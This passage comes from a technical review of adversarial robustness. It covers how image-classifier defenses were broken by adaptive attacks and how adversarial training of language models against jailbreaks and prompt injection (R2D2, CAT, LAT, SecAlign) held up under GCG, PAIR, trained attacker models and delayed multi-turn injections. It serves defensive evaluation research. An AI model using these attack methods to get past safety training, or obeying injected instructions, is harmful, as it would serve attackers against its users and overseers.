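The problem with cross-entropy loss also appears outside research on defenses. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked image classifiers for voting ballots. One momentum attack left a network with 16% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255, where a working attack would have reduced accuracy to zero. The paper attributes this to the cross-entropy loss and refines Auto-PGD to avoid the problem.

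None of these papers counts how often a new loss function loses its advantage under stronger attacks. The clearest counts are still from 2020, when 48 of 49 networks fell below their published accuracy, and 2023, when the lead of all six variants over PGD training shrank. Reporting AutoAttack results from the start leaves less room for a later correction. *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses earlier adversarial examples in training, reports these results and also tests its networks with more PGD steps and restarts. These lowered accuracy only slightly, which the paper presents as evidence against gradient masking.

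Increasing the number of PGD steps can fail to expose a broken defense if the attack uses an unsuitable loss. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 to 100 steps lowered the measured accuracy of feature scattering only from 70.9% to 68.6%, although its true robust accuracy was at most about 37%. An evaluator therefore also has to change the loss and the target class.

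## Extra layers, ensembles and test-time steps added to adversarially trained models

Some defenses keep ordinary adversarial training and add a component to the network, such as a new activation function or a step that cleans up the image. An adversarially trained network is already robust without the component, keeping anywhere from about 44% to 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When the combination scores higher, its designers credit the component. To find out what the component contributes, an evaluator has to remove it and attack the remaining network equally hard.

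Tramèr and colleagues did this for several of the thirteen defenses they broke in 2020. The table shows the ones that included adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Component | Claimed | Adaptive attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all activation | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
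| Asymmetrical training, classifier with detectors | 30% | 11% | not reported |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors only | 55% | 37% | above 37%, no figure given |

The "over 40%" figure is for a ResNet-18, the architecture used in both of those tests. Only mixup inference ended above its baseline, by 1.4 points, and Tramèr and colleagues expected a longer attack to lower its accuracy further.

### An activation function that jumps

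Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's usual ReLU units with a function that looks at a whole layer and keeps only its k largest values:

$$\phi_k(v)_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } v\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the version with the best reported results, each layer kept a tenth of its values.

Suppose a layer outputs 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and k is 2. The function passes on 5.00 and 3.01 and sets the rest to zero. If a tiny change to the image makes the third value slightly larger than the second, the function passes on the third instead. If a unit in the next layer multiplies the second value by 2 and the third by −2, its input jumps from about 6 to about −6. Because this happens in every layer, the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau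 but no information about the next jump.

The designers aimed to make gradients useless to an attacker. They tested the network with 20 to 40 attack steps and with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy. According to Tramèr and colleagues, transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated widely and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

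An attacker can avoid the jumps by estimating the slope over a wider area. Let u be random noise with one entry per pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution, and let σ set its size. The loss averaged over this noise is smooth even if the loss itself is not, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+\sigma u)\big]=\frac{1}{2\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(L(x+\sigma u)-L(x-\sigma u)\big)\,u\Big]$$

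The right-hand side uses only loss values. Each pair is a comparison of the loss at two points on opposite sides of the image, so the estimate includes any jumps between them.

Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as one of this kind, but their printed formula averages gradients, which would miss the jumps. They used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network and to nearly 0% for the adversarially trained one.

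The new activation thus removed the robustness that adversarial training would have provided, probably because the training attack also relied on gradients and so seldom found harmful perturbations for the network to learn from. RobustBench lists another network with the same activation, a DenseNet-121. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a test that included 30 restarts of the Square Attack.

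### Random masks and a stand-in for the gradient

ME-Net randomly discards some of an image's pixels, then reconstructs the image by finding a low-rank matrix that fits the remaining ones. This makes PGD harder to apply because the reconstruction has no usable derivative and the random choice of pixels changes the gradient from one run to the next.

The usual answer to the missing derivative is a stand-in. The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessing step p to get z = p(x), computes the gradient of the loss at z, and applies it to x as if the preprocessing had left the image unchanged. This works as long as p(x) looks much like x. For the randomness, the attacker averages over several draws. With both corrections, the gradient estimate is

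$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\Big|_{z=p_i(x)}$$

where p_i is the preprocessing step with the i-th random mask.

ME-Net's original evaluation used the stand-in but did not average gradients over masks. It repeated the whole attack from several starting points instead, so each step still depended on a single mask. Suppose a pixel's gradient has a mean of +1 across masks and a standard deviation of 5. If the gradients are normally distributed, a single mask gives the right sign about 58% of the time. The average over 40 masks has a standard deviation of 0.79 and gives the right sign about 90% of the time.

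By averaging gradients over 40 random draws per step, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the adversarially trained ME-Net's accuracy from 50% to 32%, which is less than a plain ResNet-18 would have scored. ME-Net had been trained on attacks that approximated the gradient without averaging, and they think those attacks were too weak for the training to help much.

They also attacked an ME-Net model that had no adversarial training, with and without its preprocessing. The full model kept 15% accuracy under their best attack, and the classifier without the preprocessing kept about 10%. Training on masked images had evidently made the classifier slightly robust. The reconstruction contributed little, since on CIFAR-10 its output was almost identical to the masked image it started from.

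### Averaging at the wrong moment

Mixup inference blends the input x with other images before classifying it. It computes 0.6x + 0.4s for each of 15 randomly chosen images s and averages the logits over the blends. The blending shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255, but it also fades the input image by the same proportion.

Its designers tried an adaptive attack that generated several adversarial examples for the same image and averaged them. If three of five examples raise a pixel value by 8/255 and the other two lower it by 8/255, the average change is only 1.6/255, a fifth of the budget. Averaging the gradients first and then taking the sign would usually move the pixel by the full 8/255 in the direction that most of the blends favor.

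Tramèr and colleagues included mixup inference's blending in the attack and averaged over it at every step. Fifty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The network without mixup inference had 42.5%, so the network's earlier adversarial training accounts for almost all of the robustness.

### An attack with the wrong goal

Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class, trained adversarially to give high scores to clean images of that class and low scores to perturbed images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and that class's detector can reject the image. In the other, the system chooses the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is low.

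Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to hold, but found a weakness in the loss that its designers had used to attack it. Against the version with only detectors, the designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do this by raising every detector's score equally, without changing the predicted class. Against the version with a classifier, the attack could use its budget on a detector that the classifier's prediction would never select.

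The new attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps of PGD per class. It first made the system predict the target class and then raised only that class's detector score. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a classifier and from 55% to 37% for the other.

Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining robustness is probably real, but it is less than PGD training gives. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the training method never attacks the detector for the correct class. That detector therefore learns to recognize clean images of its class but not perturbed ones.

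### Choosing a network at random

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed training two or more networks adversarially and choosing one at random for each image. On CIFAR-10, this randomized ensemble seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. The test used an adaptive attack that followed the gradient of the loss averaged over the networks, and the average was exact because there were so few of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can miss adversarial examples even when the networks are linear.

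An invented example with two pixel values shows how. Networks A and B each give the correct class a score of 3 and misclassify the image if that score drops below zero. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 1. Raising the first pixel by 1 adds 1 to A's score and subtracts 3 from B's. Raising the second pixel by 1 subtracts 3 from A's score and adds 1 to B's.

An attacker who follows the averaged gradient from the original image raises both pixels. Each network's score falls by 2, to 1, and both networks are still correct. An attacker who targets A instead lowers the first pixel and raises the second. A's score then falls by 4, to −1, while B's rises to 7. The system makes a mistake whenever it picks A, so its accuracy on this image is 50%, not the 100% that the averaged attack suggests.

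Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if the average accuracy doesn't rise. It lowered the accuracy of a two-network ensemble from 61.1% to 40.7%, about five points below a single adversarially trained network. Averaging, which exposed ME-Net's weakness, had hidden this one because an attacker gains from fooling just one of the networks.

### Defenses that compute at test time

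Other defenses run an optimization for each image they classify. Some alter the image to undo a possible attack, and others adjust the network's weights or internal signals. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these defenses and found them all less robust than their designers had reported.

Five of the nine used a network that was already robust. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and how much longer classification takes with the added step.

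| Defense | What it adds | Reported | Re-tested | Step removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang et al. | a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu et al. | a change to the image that raises the loss for all classes together | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra et al. | a change that raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
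| Hwang et al. | a change that makes the image look clean to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao et al. | a change that restores structure expected in natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

None of the five methods improved on the underlying network, and four had lower accuracy. The evidence that they didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. Kang and colleagues' defense lost 1.7 points in a test on 1,000 images, a difference of 17 images. Wu and colleagues' method made almost no difference on two other networks. Accuracy stayed at 59.2% on one and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on the other. Mao and colleagues' method may have done worse because Croce and colleagues had to use smaller batches. The harm is clearer for Hwang and colleagues' method, which lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100.

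The other four defenses started from networks with at most 7.7% robust accuracy. All four added some robustness, but the best reached only 33.7% and took 176 times as long to classify an image.

Some of the inflated scores arose because AutoAttack returns the original image instead of its best attempt when an attack fails. Kang and colleagues had run AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. Because the underlying network was robust, more than half of those images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with the returned images, and 52.2% when they instead kept the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that had failed on the underlying network.

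Alfarra and colleagues' method changes the image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. This can't add robustness, even in principle, because the prediction stays the same apart from rare numerical errors. The step only flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that rely on gradients or class scores. Croce and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy under attack was 66.6% with or without the step.

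### Components proposed since 2024

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that anyone can add to a finished adversarially trained network. It acts on the network's internal features. If a feature's value a is within a threshold T of that feature's average μ, the operator replaces it with the average:

$$m(a)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The operator's designers reasoned that small variations around the average matter little for recognizing objects but that attackers can exploit them. The operator adds almost no computation. However, like the k-winners-take-all activation, it has flat stretches and jumps. Its designers acknowledged that it masks gradients and also tested it with black-box and adaptive attacks.

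Under AutoAttack, the operator raised the scores of the strongest networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard now also lists results for Auto-PGD with a substitute for the operator's gradient. The table combines RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries with its separate CIFAR-100 list.

| Network | With operator, AutoAttack | With operator, stand-in gradient | Without operator |
|---|---|---|---|
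| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

In all three cases, the gain of one to two points became a loss. The networks are still among the most robust on the leaderboard, but they already were before the operator was added.

SABRE is a preprocessing step placed in front of an adversarially trained network. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that the test code used a stand-in gradient for a step that was already differentiable, which hid the useful gradient from the attack. Changing one line of code to remove the stand-in reduced accuracy under attack to 0%.

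The designers revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each version. The first revision added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. The second rounded internal values to a few levels, so the gradient was zero everywhere. Carlini ignored the rounding when computing the attack, which brought accuracy back to 0%. The last revision dropped the rounding, but running PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

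MixedNUTS, also from 2024, has held up so far. It combines the outputs of an accurate but vulnerable network and an adversarially trained one, without further training. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 at the top of the leaderboard. It therefore gains about eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The 41.80% comes from the designers' own adaptive attack, which was slightly stronger than AutoAttack, and RobustBench lists no lower result.

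Changes to the architecture can also help a little. The RaWideResNet-70-16 in the first row of the table has 71.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 has 70.69%. Both were trained with 50 million synthetic images, and their clean accuracy is almost the same.

### Weaker attackers and higher costs

A component that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. For three of the defenses, the researchers also measured accuracy under attacks computed on the network without the component.

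| Component | Attack ignores it | Attack includes it | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Hwang et al., CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Hwang et al., CIFAR-100 | 32.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Wu et al., CIFAR-10 | 65.9% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

Against the uninformed attacker, the components add 3 to 21 points. Designers could reasonably claim this gain if they stated the weaker threat model. SABRE's designers told Carlini that they meant it to resist only the attacks in their paper, but the paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks. The protection also depends on the attacker staying uninformed. Tramèr and colleagues consider tests against such attackers useful only as a sanity check, because defending against a naive attacker is not hard.

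Designers can also argue that a component makes attacks require more computation. Croce and colleagues still see promise in test-time defenses because extra computation by the defender might force even more on the attacker. Attacking the k-winners-take-all network did take two million evaluations per image. But the strongest attack on Kang and colleagues' defense ran entirely on the underlying network, so the added layer gave the attacker no extra work. The defender still has to run the extra step on every image, including the harmless ones.

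### What an honest ablation needs to show

An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each one contributes. If a component was added after training, such as MeanSparse or a purification step, the evaluator can switch it off and attack the same weights. But if the network was trained with the component, as with ME-Net, switching it off tests the classifier under conditions it wasn't trained for. The evaluator then has to compare the original network with a second one trained the same way but without the component.

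An added component has to be compared with a well-trained baseline. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the SABRE paper lists about 30% accuracy for adversarial training, which normally reaches around 90%. Hwang and colleagues' purifier seemed to help on SVHN at 12/255, raising accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack reduced the accuracy with the purifier to 25.0%, and Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training alone can reach more than 40%.

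Both systems also need attacks suited to them. The evaluator should attack the full defense through the added component, using averaging or a stand-in gradient where necessary. The evaluator should also try perturbations computed on the network without the component, including those that failed against that network, and at least one attack that uses no gradients. If the full defense still scores higher, removing its parts separately can show why. For example, when Croce and colleagues fixed the random choices in Mao and colleagues' defense, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about two points of the measured score.

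Attack code can have errors too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tested a network that combines predictions from several of its layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The first version of the report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attacks still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The researchers then saved the finished adversarial images and checked them with a separate program. The networks they tested had not been adversarially trained. The defense's designers reported higher robustness after adding adversarial training, but they did not release those networks or their training code, so outside researchers could not test how much of it came from the ensemble.

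## Adversarially trained language models

Researchers have also used adversarial training to make large language models resist two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the model obeys it while working for another person. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

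### How text differs from images

Jailbreaks have no perturbation budget. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench*, a standard test with 510 harmful requests, that the attacker may write any text. Adversarial training against jailbreaks therefore has to stop the model from producing certain outputs whatever the input, rather than keep its output steady under small changes to the input.

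The inner search also takes far more computation for text than for images. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't move it a little way along a gradient. GCG, the usual white-box attack, instead uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the request. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), this takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token string. The PGD attack used in standard adversarial training on images needs seven gradient computations.

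Deciding whether an attack worked is also harder than it is for image classifiers, where a wrong label is easy to check. Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 93.2% of their validation examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the output of real attacks and found them only slightly better than chance on average, though the sample was hard because it contained only answers that another judge had already called harmful. Still, a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can understate a model's robustness, whereas an image attack can only overstate it.

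### R2D2: training on optimized strings

Mazeika and colleagues' own defense, R2D2, trains a model against GCG. Let x be a harmful request with an adversarial string, t the start of a harmful answer and r a fixed refusal. The training program minimizes

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)+L_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The last term is an ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

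Running GCG in full takes about 20 minutes per string, which is far too slow to do for every example. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks that carry over from one training step to the next, an idea taken from "free" adversarial training. At each training step, it picks eight attacks, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Training took 16 hours on eight processors.

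The table shows attack success rates for R2D2 and for Zephyr 7B, a model from the same base without adversarial training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Prompts evolved from handwritten jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR (another language model rewrites the request) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP (similar, with a branching search) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

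R2D2 helped against every attack, but very little against PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write fluent prompts. Those two attacks succeeded only 9.3% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developers had trained it on jailbreaks written by people. Mazeika and colleagues noted R2D2's weakness themselves and suggested training on several different attacks.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports a 90% success rate against R2D2 with a prompt structured differently from the one used in its training, and 100% after an automated search improved the prompt.

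*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests because of how they were phrased. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. The model refused a harmless request to tell a story when it was phrased as a command, but answered both harmless and harmful requests that were phrased differently. Many tests of general ability had missed this because they query the model without its chat format, while safety tests use that format. A model can therefore score well on both kinds of test without being safe and useful at the same time.

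### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change smoothly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation δ to the embeddings E(x) and repeats the step

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(t\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

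ten times, within a limit on the size of δ. The result usually matches no real text, but the model learns to refuse it anyway. By their count, R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation.

The robustness from training carried over to attacks that use real text. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT model and on 40% against R2D2. One small model trained with CAPO, a variant that uses a different loss, resisted all three main attacks on all 40 test requests, although a true success rate of about 7% would be compatible with that result. The same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were needed. Computing each perturbation in one full-size step worked about as well as using ten steps, and it did not cause the collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers.

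Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attacked four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. The researchers also reported that they could still jailbreak the model by hand.

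Later tests used stronger attacks. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attacked versions of Llama 3 8B with natural-language prompts written by a separate language model. The table also includes *MixAT* (2025), which combines embedding attacks with text attacks, and DAT, Hu and colleagues' own method. The last row counts a request as broken if any of five attacks worked.

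| Attack | No defense | CAT | LAT | MixAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 15% | 3% | 8% |
| Natural-language prompts | 98% | 88% | 94% | 77% | 32% |
| Any of five attacks | 100% | 88% | 94% | 77% | 36% |

This is an independent test of LAT. Two of the researchers had helped design CAT, so for CAT they were correcting their own earlier assessment.

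*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trained an attacker model on the defended model's answers. With up to 512 tries per request, the attacker succeeded on 57% of requests against CAT, 55% against LAT and 73% against the undefended model. With the same number of tries, GCG had reached only 2% against CAT and 10% against LAT. The two defenses therefore seem to add some robustness, but far less than the GCG results suggest. A judge model produced these figures, and the paper's manual check of results on other models found that such judges can greatly exaggerate success.

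DAT did considerably better in Hu and colleagues' tests. It applies CAT's embedding attack to a much wider range of prompts, which a language model generates to fit known harmful answers. It needed both parts. Training on the varied prompts without the embedding attack lowered the success rate of natural-language prompts to 23%, but an attack that makes many random changes to the text still worked 88% of the time.

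DAT's results should be read with caution because its training prompts came from the same method as the strongest test attack, although the requests were different, and because the test with the trained attacker did not include DAT. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on a test of this fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as CAT's.

Theory supports some transfer between attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues showed that training on short adversarial strings can protect against much longer ones. That result concerns longer attacks of the same form, which are also the attacks these models have resisted best.

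### Training against injected instructions

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. If a user asks for a summary of a hotel review that contains the sentence "Write a poem instead," a robust model summarizes the review and ignores that sentence.

*StruQ* (2024) separates the instruction from the data with special markers, which a filter removes from any outside text. It then fine-tunes the model on examples with simulated injections in the data, so that it learns to follow only the real instruction. *SecAlign* (2024) keeps the markers but trains on pairs of answers. The preferred answer y⁺ follows the user and the rejected answer y⁻ follows the injection. The loss is

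$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where p₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred answer more strongly than it did before. Meta SecAlign, a later version, also varies the position of the injection and uses answers that the model itself generated, as *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes.

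In the first evaluations, handwritten injections almost never worked, and *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists the reported success rates under GCG as 4% for StruQ and 0% for SecAlign. The SecAlign paper suggested that securing language models against injection might be easier than securing image classifiers, but re-evaluations soon contradicted this.

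| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Attacker in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 4% | over 80% | GCG, on more varied tasks |
| StruQ | 4% | all cases tested | model trained to attack it |
| SecAlign | 0% | 72% | GCG, on one of two benchmarks |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% | automated search adapted to the defense |

The two GCG results come from *A Critical Evaluation* and the other two from Nasr and colleagues, who checked all their successful attacks by hand. The 2% for Meta SecAlign came from a fixed list of injections.

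Two papers from March 2026 confirm that Meta SecAlign is weak. In *PISmith*, fixed attacks seldom worked on the 8-billion-parameter version, and search methods had average success rates of 11% to 21% in a single try. An attacker model trained by trial and error reached 87% in one try and 100% in ten. *Claudini* used AI agents to design new attack algorithms on unrelated models. The best new algorithm succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version, while the strongest earlier algorithm reached 82% after tuning.

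Meta SecAlign does help against simple attacks, but how much depends on the test. *Heads of Security* (2026) measured a 5% success rate for basic injections against the large version and 16% against the undefended model. Meta SecAlign's own test program, which formats the prompts differently and uses other cases, gives 0.5%. With small models, a low success rate may not show that the defense works. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), no attack succeeded against either the small Meta SecAlign or the undefended model. The undefended model had completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the injected ones.

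Newer methods train on stronger or more varied attacks. *SecPO* (2026) combines a new preference loss with adversarial training and reports that the average success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 92.6% to 9.2%, with almost no change in general ability. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains on many successful rewordings of injections. The most effective of six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on one model and 5.0% on another. Both methods were tested by their own designers, and Meta SecAlign's early attack success rates were even lower, so neither result is reliable until outsiders have attacked the models.

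### Old failures and new ones

StruQ and SecAlign failed much as one-step training does. Their training injections came from fixed recipes that did not adapt as the model changed, so the model learned to resist those recipes. Nasr and colleagues make the same comparison. They argue that only attacks optimized during training have produced meaningful robustness in image models, and that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training.

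Weak tests also inflated the results, as they did for image defenses. Testing on fixed lists of injections made Meta SecAlign look almost perfect, and testing with GCG made CAT look far stronger than it was.

It is less clear whether misleading gradients played a part. The SecAlign paper reported that GCG could quickly drive its loss close to zero against StruQ but not against SecAlign, and took this as a sign of robustness. GCG later succeeded against SecAlign on other tasks, so its slow progress was poor evidence of robustness. The slow progress doesn't establish gradient masking either, because searching over tokens is difficult even when the gradients are accurate. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one usually suggests gradient masking, but it is weak evidence for CAT because GCG only adds a short string, while the stronger black-box attacks rewrite the whole prompt.

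R2D2, CAT and LAT failed in a new way. All three methods optimize attacks during training, and the models became much harder to fool with optimized strings, but attackers then succeeded with fluent prompts. The equivalent for an image classifier would be rotating the picture, which a per-pixel threat model excludes. A jailbreak defense can't exclude any kind of prompt, because its purpose is to prevent harmful answers to all of them.

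Attackers can also spread an attack over time. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the large version of Meta SecAlign in 2,002 simulated tasks. Training had reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero, but injected instructions meant to take effect only after a later message from the user worked 11.8% of the time. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the new message came from a trusted source. The training had covered only single exchanges. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found a similar gap for jailbreaks. Against all four defenses tested, people who spread their requests over several messages succeeded more often than six automated attacks.

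Language models still have no equivalent of AutoAttack. In part of Nasr and colleagues' study, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers, working as a group, succeeded in all of them. A defense that withstands current automated attacks may therefore fail against human attackers.
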